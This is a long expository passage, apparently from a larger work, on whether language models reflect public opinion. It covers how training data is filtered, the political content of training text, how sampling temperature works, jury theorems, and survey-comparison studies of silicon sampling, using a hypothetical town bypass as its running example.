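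Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, the average score was one percentage point higher where local house prices were double, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. A school in an entirely rural county would score about seven points below a similar school in an entirely urban one. Together, the factors explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools, and the sample included only schools that used a particular website template.

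Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about five points. That is a drawback for learning what people want, because people tend to write about their own wishes in the first person.

Lucy and colleagues found a similar pattern among adults' websites. They scored pages with a classifier trained on the same kinds of sources as GPT-3's, then simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth. This would have removed 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 24 percent of estate agents'. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth would have retained 38 percent of news correspondents' pages and 37 percent of game developers'. Across occupations, pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored slightly worse. Much of what home inspectors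 and estate agents put online is presumably advertising, so removing it may lose few opinions.

The filters didn't always favour the powerful. Nearly all of them were more likely to keep pages by individuals than pages by organisations, even within the same topic. A country's economic output had no significant relationship with its pages' scores. Topic generally mattered more than who or where the author was, so a filter's effect on a group depends heavily on what its members write about.

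### How small preferences multiply

Three differences multiply: how much people write, how often their text passes a filter, and how often developers repeat it. Suppose the town has 1,000 adults. Group A's 300 members write 60 million tokens in total, and Group B's 700 members write 40 million. The filter keeps half of Group A's text and a fifth of Group B's. Developers then use half of Group A's filtered text three times and the rest of the filtered text from both groups once.

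| Stage | Group A's tokens | Group B's tokens | Group A's share of the text | Weight of one member of A relative to one of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 60 million | 40 million | 60% | 3.5 |
| After filtering | 30 million | 8 million | 79% | 8.75 |
| After repetition | 60 million | 8 million | 88% | 17.5 |

Group A makes up 30 percent of the town but 88 percent of the training text. On average, its members write 3.5 times as much as other residents, their text is 2.5 times as likely to be kept, and repetition doubles what remains. Together, these factors give each member an average of 17.5 times as much training text as each other resident (3.5 × 2.5 × 2).

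Now suppose that 80 percent of Group A and 30 percent of Group B support the bypass, and that each group's text reflects its members' views before and after filtering. Support is 45 percent in the town but 60 percent in the unfiltered text, because Group A writes more. Filtering raises it to 74 percent in the training text, adding 14 percentage points to an existing error of 15, even though the developers did not consider anyone's opinion. A model might still learn to tell the two groups apart, but it would have much less of Group B's writing to learn from.

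These figures are invented, and the measured differences between groups in school newspapers are far smaller. But a real data recipe has more steps, and a group whose writing is informal, short and about domestic life could lose a little of its share of the data at several of them.

### Politics in the training text

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled about 474,000 English documents from the main Olmo 3 mixture, excluding code and mathematics, and used AI models to label their political leaning. About 94 percent were neutral or not political, 3.8 percent leaned left and 2.2 percent leaned right, a left-to-right ratio of 1.77 to 1. On a test set of news articles, the labelling method correctly identified 59 percent of left-leaning articles and 75 percent of right-leaning ones, so the true ratio may be higher.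 The study did not compare this ratio with the balance of opinion in any population.

The ratio was higher in two less curated datasets, at 2.27 in RefinedWeb and 2.55 in the Pile. In the more heavily filtered text for Olmo 3's midtraining, it was 1.66. This counts against the view that quality filters cause the left-leaning answers researchers have found in many models. It doesn't prove that filtering reduces the lean, because the datasets also differ in age and sources.

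Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in training text with models' answers. To measure the text's position on each of eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, they subtracted the number of documents opposing a position from the number supporting it and divided by the total of both. To measure the models' positions, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, presenting each in 72 versions and sampling 30 answers to each version. The correlation between models' positions and those in their training text averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

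These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem that models absorb the politics of their data, because each rests on only eight issues. The pretraining datasets' positions also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably match a dataset it had never trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that the result doesn't establish causation.

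Xu and colleagues compared models' answers with both their training text and public opinion. They used 32 survey questions about US Supreme Court cases, each answered by at least 1,500 people. To estimate the position of the training text, they searched five datasets for documents about each case and had an AI model score how much each document supported the court's decision. The eight models' answers correlated strongly with the text's positions but not strongly with the survey responses. Only two of the models had certainly trained on the dataset they were compared with, so for most of the others the researchers used the nearest public equivalent.

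The best evidence that data choices affect a model's politics comes from experiments that change the data. Feng and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) trained small models further on partisan news and Reddit posts, and the models' answers generally moved slightly towards the politics of the new text. Waight and colleagues got a large shift when they trained Llama 2 further on Chinese state media. These experiments add text to a finished model. Researchers rarely vary the initial pretraining because it is so expensive to repeat, and it remains uncertain how much of a model's politics comes from ordinary filters and mixture weights.

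### What filtering for skill leaves in place

Developers have a good answer to the charge that they filter out opinions they dislike. They want models that can reason, write code and get facts right, and raw web text contains vast amounts of spam and garble. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another recipe for preparing web data, reports that its rule-based filter removed about 10 percent of documents, mainly for faults such as garbled text and broken sentences. The shares of major topics fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. An audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), gives an example of a political sentence that passed every pretraining filter in the audit, although all the guardrails, which are separate models that screen for unsafe content, flagged it.

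The choices also improve the skills that developers measure. Small models that the Olmo 3 developers trained on the optimised web mixture did better on average than those trained on the natural one, and did slightly worse on only 13 of 54 tests. Giving everyone equal weight would often be a mistake. A model should rely more on traffic engineers than on the average person when a resident asks how many lorries a bypass would divert, but it should give the engineers no extra weight when she asks what the town wants. Developers use the same body of training text for both kinds of question.

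Filtering still affects which views remain in the data, because the features a filter measures correlate with opinions it doesn't measure. In the school newspaper study, papers from Democratic-leaning counties tended to score higher, although the classifier had no information about how anyone voted. A filter can leave the mix of topics almost unchanged, as in *CuraWeb*, and still change whose writing on those topics is kept.

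Filters also may not select for accuracy. Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of GPT-3's classifier on articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets and found no significant difference in scores. The scores it gave student essays depended far more on the essay question than on examiners' marks. It scored Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry lower than fan fiction. Newer classifiers use different examples and may do better, but somebody still has to choose those examples. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, argues that such choices reflect developers' values.

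Developers may need to filter less than they have assumed to train a capable model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested whether models can learn from text that standard filters discard. In its data, an English filter left 28.2 percent of the tokens and a filter for repetitive text left 45.3 percent. It concludes that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality data. If that holds for the largest models, developers could keep more of the informal writing they now discard.

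The economist Maximilian Kasy argues that disputes about AI are mostly about who chooses its objective and seldom about whether AI achieves it. In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, Kasy (2025) thinks that owners' values enter language models most explicitly in post-training, and calls the models before that stage "essentially a compressed version of the entire internet". The Olmo 3 recipe suggests that developers' objectives matter before post-training too, because its developers chose the tests that determined how much of the text would be about software.

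### Could developers set fair weights?

Developers would struggle to weight web pages as the Xbox pollsters weighted their respondents, because few pages state their authors' traits. Even among the websites in *AboutMe*, all of which describe their owners, the researchers could assign a country to only 63 percent. They did not try to identify race or gender, because people state these less often and the risk of getting them wrong is high. Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking authors' demographics at scale would be invasive surveillance. Developers also could not easily count each person once, as a pollster does, because one person may write under several names and a page may have many authors.

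Even if developers knew who wrote everything, they would still be short of text. In the example, Group B should supply 70 percent of the training tokens but has only 8 million left after filtering. If developers use Group A's 30 million surviving tokens once each, they need 70 million from Group B and must use its text almost nine times. The Olmo 3 developers allow at most seven uses, and they cite research showing that returns diminish quickly after a handful. To avoid repeating text, developers could instead cut Group A to 3.4 million tokens, but they would lose almost nine-tenths of its surviving text. Relaxing the filter would reduce the repetition without discarding Group A's text. If the filter kept half of Group B's writing, as it does for Group A, Group B would have 20 million tokens, and developers would need to use each only 3.5 times.

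Developers could also choose a data mixture without identifying who wrote each page. The Olmo 3 developers found that the best mixture depended on the tests they used. Favouring coding tests, for example, produced a mixture better suited to coding. They could add survey questions to the tests and search for a mixture whose models predict how the public answered. But the mixture might fit those questions by coincidence and fail on others, so the developers would have to check it against surveys they had not used. They would also have to decide which country's surveys to use and how much skill in mathematics to give up for a closer fit.

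## What kind of aggregate does learning to predict text produce?

After developers choose the training text, pretraining adjusts the model to reduce its error on that text. The error for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Reducing it pulls the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the text.

### Why a model copies proportions

Suppose the words "On the bypass, I am" appear 100 times in the training text, followed by "for" 80 times and by "against" 20 times. If q is the probability that a model gives to "for", its average error is −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q). This error is lowest, at 0.50, when q is 0.8, the share in the text. An even split, with q at 0.5, gives an average error of 0.69. Putting nearly all the probability on "for", with q at 0.99, gives 0.93, because each "against" then has an error of 4.6.

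*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the general rule:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

Here p is the distribution of the text, q is the model's distribution and H(p, q) is the average error. H(p) is the text's own unpredictability. D(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra error from q differing from p, and it is zero only when the two match. In the example, H(p) is 0.50, and the extra error is 0.19 for the hedging model and 0.43 for the overconfident one. Training can reduce only the extra error, so it moves the model towards p.

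Real models match the text only roughly, because most contexts never recur word for word and a model has to generalise from similar ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this leads to false statements even when the training text contains none. They expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. An opinion that one resident posted once is probably hard to learn for the same reason, and a model may substitute a plausible one.

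Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how closely models match the frequencies in their training texts, using math problems and models that are small by current standards. Each problem appeared with a correct solution in half of the texts and a wrong one in the other half. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error-making program could have written. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct share stayed between 49 and 51 percent in models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters. When the errors were random, it was 54 to 57 percent. In a smaller model trained on four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution got 36 percent of the probability, although correct solutions made up 20 percent of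 the texts. A different kind of consistent false rule got somewhat less probability than the correct solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation for that.

If opinions behave the same way, a campaign whose members all make the same argument would keep its share of the probability, while a hundred residents with a hundred unrelated objections would lose some of theirs. Krestnikov did not test opinions, so this is only a guess.

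### A mixture of writers

Copying the proportions in the text would be enough if they matched the proportions in the town. A formula shows why they may not:

p(y | x) = Σ<sub>g</sub> p(g | x) p(y | x, g)

Here x is the context, y is the continuation, and g is a group of authors. The last term is the probability that a member of group g would continue x with y. The term before it, p(g | x), is the group's share of the writing in that context, and the sum runs over all groups. This share can be very different from the group's share of the population, because it counts only people who write in that kind of context and depends on how their text was filtered and weighted for training.

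Suppose the town's 1,000 adults are evenly split on the bypass, and 20 percent of supporters post one comment each, while 5 percent of opponents do. That makes 100 comments in favour and 25 against, so 80 percent of the comments are in favour. Getting better at predicting the comments cannot correct this, because a model that gave the two sides equal probability would match the town's opinion but predict the comments less accurately, and training would push it back towards 80 percent.

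Dividing each side's comments by its rate of commenting recovers the even split, since 100 ÷ 0.20 and 25 ÷ 0.05 are both 500. But the comments don't reveal those rates. A town of the same size where 80 percent support the bypass and everyone is equally likely to post could produce the same 125 comments. No learning system could distinguish the two towns from those comments without other evidence, such as a published poll. If the training text contains one, a model given the words "A survey of residents found that" might continue with the poll's figure instead of the commenters' 80 percent.

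The model's answer also depends on the context. Suppose 15 of the 25 opponents and 5 of the 100 supporters mention walking a dog in the meadows. After a sentence about a dog walk, a good model should give support a probability of 25 percent. So the same model gives 80 percent in one context and 25 percent in another, and neither matches the actual level of support in the town.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated this kind of mixture with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small model on 10,000 articles without saying who wrote which. Of the articles the model produced, 31 percent fitted the first kind of author, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the third. Halfway through an article, the model's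 internal state was enough to identify the kind of author with 98 percent accuracy.

The model had therefore learned the authors separately instead of blending them. Andreas argues that we have no reason to expect such a model as a whole to hold beliefs, since the beliefs belong to the individual authors it imitates. Andreas acknowledges that real models separate authors less cleanly. To the extent that they do separate them, silicon sampling can draw on those authors' distinct views, but a council can learn very little from a single answer to a single question.

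### Sampling and temperature

Software can turn these probabilities into an answer in more than one way. If it picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, about 80 percent of new conversations about the bypass will produce a supporter's answer. Most systems also have a setting called temperature, T, which changes the odds. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one.

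At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the software squares them, so 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, and then rescales them to sum to 1, which raises support to 94 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always chooses the likeliest answer, and support reaches 100 percent. An evenly split town now appears unanimous, although the model and its training text have not changed.

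Low temperatures can favour the smaller side if its members word their opinions more uniformly, because the software chooses one token at a time. Suppose the supporters' comments begin in ten different ways, each with a probability of 8 percent, while all the opponents' comments begin with "Save". The likeliest first word is "Save", so software that always picks the likeliest token writes an opponent's comment every time. At a temperature of 0.5, the supporters' share of the generated comments falls from 80 to 62 percent.

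Operators could avoid these distortions by sampling at a temperature of 1, but the text would be worse. Cao (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that errors build up as a text grows longer, at a similar rate in large and small models. The standard remedy is truncation, which discards the least likely tokens before one is chosen. According to Cao, this improves the text but makes it less diverse. If 70 percent of comments want the bypass, 25 percent a lorry ban and 5 percent a high street without cars, a rule that discards anything below 10 percent changes the shares to 74, 26 and zero percent. The rule is meant to remove garbled text, but it can also remove unusual opinions because it selects only by probability. Post-training can narrow the range of answers further before any of these settings apply.

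None of these methods takes an average, and an average might not be useful anyway. Suppose half of the commenters want a four-lane road and half want no road. Sampling returns one of those two views, whereas a chatbot that averaged them would report that residents favour a two-lane road, which none of the commenters asked for.

### Polls, votes and markets

A good poll of the town would find support close to 50 percent, because it would also reach residents who don't post. A referendum might not match that figure. If 20 percent of supporters and 5 percent of opponents voted, the result would also be 80 to 20. But the opponents would have known that a vote was taking place, what it would decide and how officials would count it. People who complained about lorries in 2019 didn't know that anyone would treat their comments as votes.

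A market weights people by the money they are willing and able to spend, which is hardly more democratic than weighting them by how much they write. But a market can correct itself, because traders can profit by betting against prices they think are wrong, and their bets move those prices. A resident who thinks a model is wrong about the town gains nothing by posting another comment, and the developer may not train a new model on it for months.

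Whoever sets a language model's temperature in effect chooses the counting rule. A temperature of 1 resembles proportional representation, in which parties get seats in proportion to their votes, while a temperature near zero resembles a winner-takes-all election. Operators usually choose the temperature to make the text read well, and users may not know what temperature was chosen.

### Juries, and why copies don't count

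The hope that a crowd's text contains more wisdom than any one writer's has a mathematical precedent in the first jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. The theorem concerns a group that decides between two options by majority vote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it assumes that the members are competent (each is more likely to be right than wrong) and that they judge independently of one another.

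If 105 judges are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 85 percent of the time, and that figure approaches 100 percent as the group grows. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each judge is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 15 percent of the time.

Now suppose the judges are 105 web pages that copy five sources, with 21 pages copying each source. There are only five separate judgements, so the majority is right about 59 percent of the time. The copying makes agreement look more widespread than it is. Removing duplicates does not solve this, because it misses paraphrases.

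Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In a later review, *Jury Theorems* (2016), they argue that independence and competence are also in tension. Residents who have all read the same traffic study are better informed than those who have read nothing, but if the study is wrong, they will all make the same mistake. Krestnikov's models had a similar weakness, since random errors lost some of their share while a consistent false rule mostly kept its share.

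Under some conditions, though, a model can outperform the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on records of online chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1,300. With the temperature close to zero, both played at a level of around 1,500. The researchers prove that a low temperature acts as a majority vote among the players, which removes blunders that only a few of them would make. Without a low temperature, the model in their proof averages the players and cannot beat the best of them. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass those players, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity in the games.

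Chess moves can be judged by who wins the game. Jury theorems also need a standard of correctness, and *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls the existence of an objectively correct option their main metaphysical assumption. Whether a bypass would take most of the lorries off the high street has a correct answer, so if enough commenters know something about traffic and don't all rely on one source, sampling the model at a low temperature may remove mistakes. But a resident who would rather keep the meadows than build the bypass has not misjudged anything, so leaving out her view does not make the answer more accurate.

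Some theories of democracy treat votes as judgements about what would be best for the community as a whole, and assume that this question has a correct answer. A defender could treat residents' comments about the town in the same way. But many commenters, such as a haulage firm and a dog walker, are each describing what would suit them rather than independently judging the same question.

### A new kind of market or election?

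*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) gives the most favourable account of what this kind of aggregate could be. It compares large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy, all technologies that let people use information that others have gathered. It rejects the view that a large model is an intelligent agent.

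On this account, the fact that a model loses information is not a serious objection. A price reduces everything that producers and buyers know about copper to one number, and an election result reduces millions of opinions to a list of winners. Both are useful because they are much simpler than what they summarise. Farrell and colleagues think large models do something similar for written culture, and that people can then work with the result in new ways. For instance, they suggest having models with different perspectives debate one another, which might bring out more of the variety in the text than one model's usual answer does.

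They acknowledge that because a model learns to reproduce text well on average, it is least accurate about whatever is rare in its training data or entirely new, and that this could make culture more uniform. They also note that central banks before 2008 watched a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability was building.

A summary can also favour some people over others. Grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators then mixed just enough good wheat into poor wheat to sell it at a higher grade, at the farmers' expense. The farmers knew they were losing money but had trouble explaining how. A group whose views are left out of a model's usual answers would probably have even more trouble explaining what happened, because it can't inspect how the model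 sorts views.

This account offers some support for the claim about collective will. A council could learn something useful from a model that reflects public opinion imperfectly, just as it can from an election. But the older technologies have safeguards. Farrell and colleagues mention election law, libel law and deposit insurance, and stress that people had to fight for such protections. A town that used a model as a kind of election would have no electoral roll, no recount and no agreed way to challenge the result.

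Farrell, a political scientist, doesn't propose such a use either. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a Programmable Mutter post about a paper he wrote with Hahrie Han, he complains that many people in AI would prefer a democracy without the politics. A model and an election can be compared in how they condense information, but that doesn't mean one could replace the other.

### A map of somewhere else

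In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, the philosopher Quentin Ruyant doubts that a language model represents what people have written. The paper starts with the example of a traveller who uses a map of Lisbon to find his way around Brussels. The map still represents Lisbon, whatever the traveller intends. Ruyant concludes that norms of appropriate use determine what a map or model represents, and that neither resemblance nor a user's intention is enough.

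A language model's makers set the norms that apply to it, first through filtering and then through post-training, so a continuation gets a high probability partly because it is the kind of text they want. Ruyant therefore argues that a model represents a class of appropriate text its makers have constructed. Each conversation is an imaginary example from that class, and the user supplies the link to the real world.

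If this is right, a council that asks a chatbot what the town wants gets what a suitable assistant might say about a town like this one, and would be mistaken to treat that as the residents' own view. A more accurate model would not fix this, because it would still be predicting what the assistant would say rather than what the residents want.

The argument is stronger for assistants than for base models. Ruyant accepts that the norms applied during data cleaning are fairly general and mostly concern language and knowledge, while post-training adds much more specific ones. The view that models condense human writing seems closer to the truth for base models, since a base model learns to match its training text and people wrote most of that text for their own reasons. However, developers have already filtered and weighted the text.

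Norms can also change. On Ruyant's view, they can come from an established practice or an institution as well as from a maker. If statisticians agreed on a way to question models about public opinion and regularly checked the answers against surveys, a model might come to represent public opinion in his sense, at least for the questions that passed the check.

A council might not need a model that represents the population, because the model's answers could be evidence about the population even if Ruyant is right about what the model represents. Climate scientists estimate the rainfall of past centuries from tree rings, which nobody designed to represent rainfall. They can do this because they have compared recent rings with rain gauge records. A council would likewise need to compare the model's answers with what people say when asked.

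## How closely do models' answers match what people say in surveys?

To check a model's answers against a population, researchers ask it questions from a survey that thousands of people have already taken, then compare the answers. People sometimes tell surveys what sounds respectable rather than what they think, and a model that matched a survey perfectly would match those answers too. But a good survey also reaches people who never post anything online.

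### How researchers score a match

Many survey questions have ordered options, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". The usual score for these comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*:

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other, where moving everyone's answer by one option counts as 1. The score is 1 if the distributions are identical, and 0 if all the people's answers are at one end of the scale and all the model's answers are at the other.

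Suppose the council asks residents how much the lorries bother them, and 10, 40, 40 and 10 percent choose the four options, in order. A model chooses the second option every time. The running totals over the first three options are 10, 50 and 90 percent for the residents, and 0, 100 and 100 percent for the model. The gaps between these totals are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, so W is 0.7 and the score is 0.77.

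Guessing 25 percent for every option would score 0.90 without any knowledge of the town, so even a respectable-sounding score is hard to interpret without a baseline like this one.

Another common measure, total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, so lower is better. It ignores the order of the options. In the example, it is 0.60 for the model and 0.30 for uniform guessing.

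### The first comparisons

Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. They compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public overall than any model was. Most of the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' answers on climate change differ from Republicans'.

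The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. One of them, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, and its answers implied that over 99 percent of people approved of Joe Biden. No large group agrees that strongly, so its answers were a poor match even for liberals, whom it most resembled. All the models' answers were a poor match for those of people over 65, widowed people and regular worshippers.

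*Out of One, Many*, the study that introduced silicon sampling, had reported more encouraging results. It gave GPT-3 short backstories based on real participants in a long-running American election survey, and the simulated answers reproduced many of the survey's patterns. In its hardest test, according to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model was given eleven of a participant's answers and supplied a twelfth. The original researchers checked whether the answers formed the right patterns across the whole sample, but not whether each participant's answer was right.

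Two replies in 2024 questioned how far such results could be trusted. Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied too little and changed with the prompt's wording and with model updates (described in Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*). Even if the average is right, too little variation would lead an analyst to conclude that residents agree when they don't.

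Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' answers depended heavily on the order of the options and the letters attached to them. If a model tends to answer "A", a council can raise the model's apparent support for a bypass by listing it first. Researchers can cancel this out by averaging over different orders. But *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reports that when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for it, the answers moved towards a uniform distribution. This means that much of what had looked like opinion came from the models' tendency to pick certain letters.

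*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries, using one post-trained model from Anthropic and 2,556 questions from international surveys. By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not make its answers more similar to Russians' answers.

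Naming a country in the question changed the model's answers, though they could still be far off. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent, although about 31 percent of both Americans and Russians choose that answer. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from Russia would respond, that probability rose to 73.9 percent. The model gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5 percent, although 42.1 percent of Russians choose it. Naming Russia replaced an answer that was too liberal for Russians with a stereotype of them, and the model's explanation was that Russians generally hold conservative views on sexuality.

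### Playing people and predicting totals

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emulate or Estimate?* that many of these conflicting results come from confusing emulation, in which a model answers as individual respondents, with estimation, in which it directly states the share of people who give each answer. A model that is good at emulation may be poor at estimation.

They tested both on 59 economics questions, each with four options, from a September 2019 Pew survey. They used three pairs of open models, each pair a base model and its post-trained version. Each model had to reproduce the answers of Americans in general and of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

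For emulation, the researchers generated 100 answers per question. Base models continued an interview script in which the participant had already said, for instance, "I am a Democrat". The researchers told post-trained models to answer as a person with that trait. Neither saw the answer options, so the order of the options couldn't affect their answers. Another AI model then assigned each free-text answer to an option. For estimation, the models saw the options and gave a percentage for each.

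The table shows the total variation distance from the real answers, averaged over the seven conditions. Uniform guessing gets 0.271.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.142 |

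The base models were better at emulation in every comparison. The post-trained models did much worse than uniform guessing, mainly because they kept giving nearly the same answer. Pairs of their answers to the same question shared 8 to 14 times as much wording as pairs from a base model, even though the researchers set a high temperature to encourage variety. At estimation, the post-trained models were better in two of the three model pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger commercial model, was the best.

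Despite their advantage in emulation, the base models beat uniform guessing in only 11 of 21 comparisons by total variation distance. By Wasserstein distance, they beat it in 20 of 21, so their mistakes tended to be close to the right option. The AI model that sorted the answers also added some error, since it agreed with a human annotator on only 74 percent of a test sample. More accurate sorting might make emulation look somewhat better.

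Claude's error of 0.142 is about what a pollster would typically get by interviewing a random sample of 20 people on a question whose answers split 10/40/40/10. Uniform guessing is about as accurate as asking five or six people, and a sample of 400 would have an error of about 0.03. Claude's estimates clearly contain information about Americans' opinions, but a council that could reach 50 randomly chosen residents would probably learn more by asking them.

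The baseline also casts doubt on some older results. For the public as a whole, uniform guessing on these questions would score 0.82 on Santurkar and colleagues' scale. In their breakdowns by ideology and income, ada, a small early base model, was the best match for every group, with scores of 0.79 to 0.83. It was also the only model that generally failed to move closer to a group when the prompt described that group. Ada may have scored well largely because it gave every answer a similar probability, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions.

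Base and post-trained models also differed in how they represented groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between the answers of each pair of the six groups. The base models shrank these distances to about 70 percent of their real size but got their relative sizes roughly right, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75. The post-trained models doubled the distances, and their correlations were weaker, at 0.35 to 0.59. Some researchers complain that models blur groups together and others that models exaggerate group differences, and both may be right about the models they tested.

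The same distinction explains much of the earlier disagreement. Studies with disappointing results mostly asked post-trained models to play individuals, which is what those models do worst. Several of the studies with encouraging results used base models. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model answers as an assistant playing a Democrat, which narrows the range of Democrats it can play. They couldn't test the base version of a leading commercial model, because companies don't release them, so the pattern may not hold for the largest models.

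Gong and colleagues found the same contrast within a single post-trained model, GPT-4o-mini, which is old by current standards. They took 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each question and group, they had the model answer 20 times as a member of the group, and separately had it state the group's distribution of answers once. Stating the distribution was more accurate in 77 percent of the 1,680 cases. In many cases the 20 simulated people gave identical answers, which helped only when the real group was also nearly unanimous.

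Both studies found larger errors for conservatives. Claude's average error was about 0.12 for Democrats and for very liberal people, 0.16 for Republicans and 0.17 for very conservative people. The base models beat uniform guessing every time when playing Democrats and very liberal people, but never when playing Republicans and very conservative people. This is partly because Republicans' answers were more evenly spread, which makes uniform guessing harder to beat, but the base models' errors were also larger for Republicans.

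### Accurate totals, wrong groups

A model can be right about a whole population and wrong about every group in it. Suppose half of a town's residents live near the high street, and 60 percent of them support a proposed bypass, compared with 40 percent of residents elsewhere. A model that estimates support at 90 percent near the high street and 10 percent elsewhere gets the town's total right, at 50 percent. But a council that relied on it would think the two areas strongly disagreed, when opinion is divided within each.

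*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found errors of this kind in four post-trained models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers described real respondents to two surveys, one of Americans and one covering 63 countries, and asked the models how each person would answer. When the models gave a probability for each option, their combined answers for the American survey were very close to the real totals.

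The models' answers badly exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but they explained 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 percent for people and as much as 67 percent for a model. Someone using the models to find which group felt most strongly about an issue would have picked the wrong group in 50 to 72 percent of cases.

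Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a lookup table, which predicts that each person will give the most common answer among people with the same traits. On the American survey, the table was right 59 percent of the time and no model beat it. On the international survey, the table was right 39 percent of the time, and the models were right 17 to 25 percent of the time when they gave a single answer. The table has the advantage of being built from half of the survey, so it can't replace a survey. But anyone who already has such a survey would do better to use the table than to ask a chatbot to answer as the respondents would.

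Models also exaggerate how closely people's opinions on different issues are related. People's views on climate policy, for example, are usually only weakly related to their views on health care for veterans. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had three models simulate people in three American surveys, given their age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The correlations between simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as among real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three, was the most extreme on every measure. But Bang and colleagues tested it on only one of the surveys, and it answered all of a person's questions together, which may have made its answers more consistent.

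A simulated public like this would mislead anyone looking for compromise. Towns often reach agreements because people who disagree about one issue agree about another, and a simulation in which everyone follows a party line has few such people.

Raising the temperature weakens these correlations by making each simulated person's answers erratic, whereas real people mostly give the same answers when polled again ten days later. Bang and colleagues found that with the usual remedies, such as higher temperatures and instructions to be diverse, one model's simulated people were only 33 to 59 percent as consistent as real ones. They got better results by giving each simulated person a fixed set of departures from the party line and adjusting the totals to match published polls. Even then, the errors were larger than the differences between two samples of real people, and the method can't be used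 without an existing poll.

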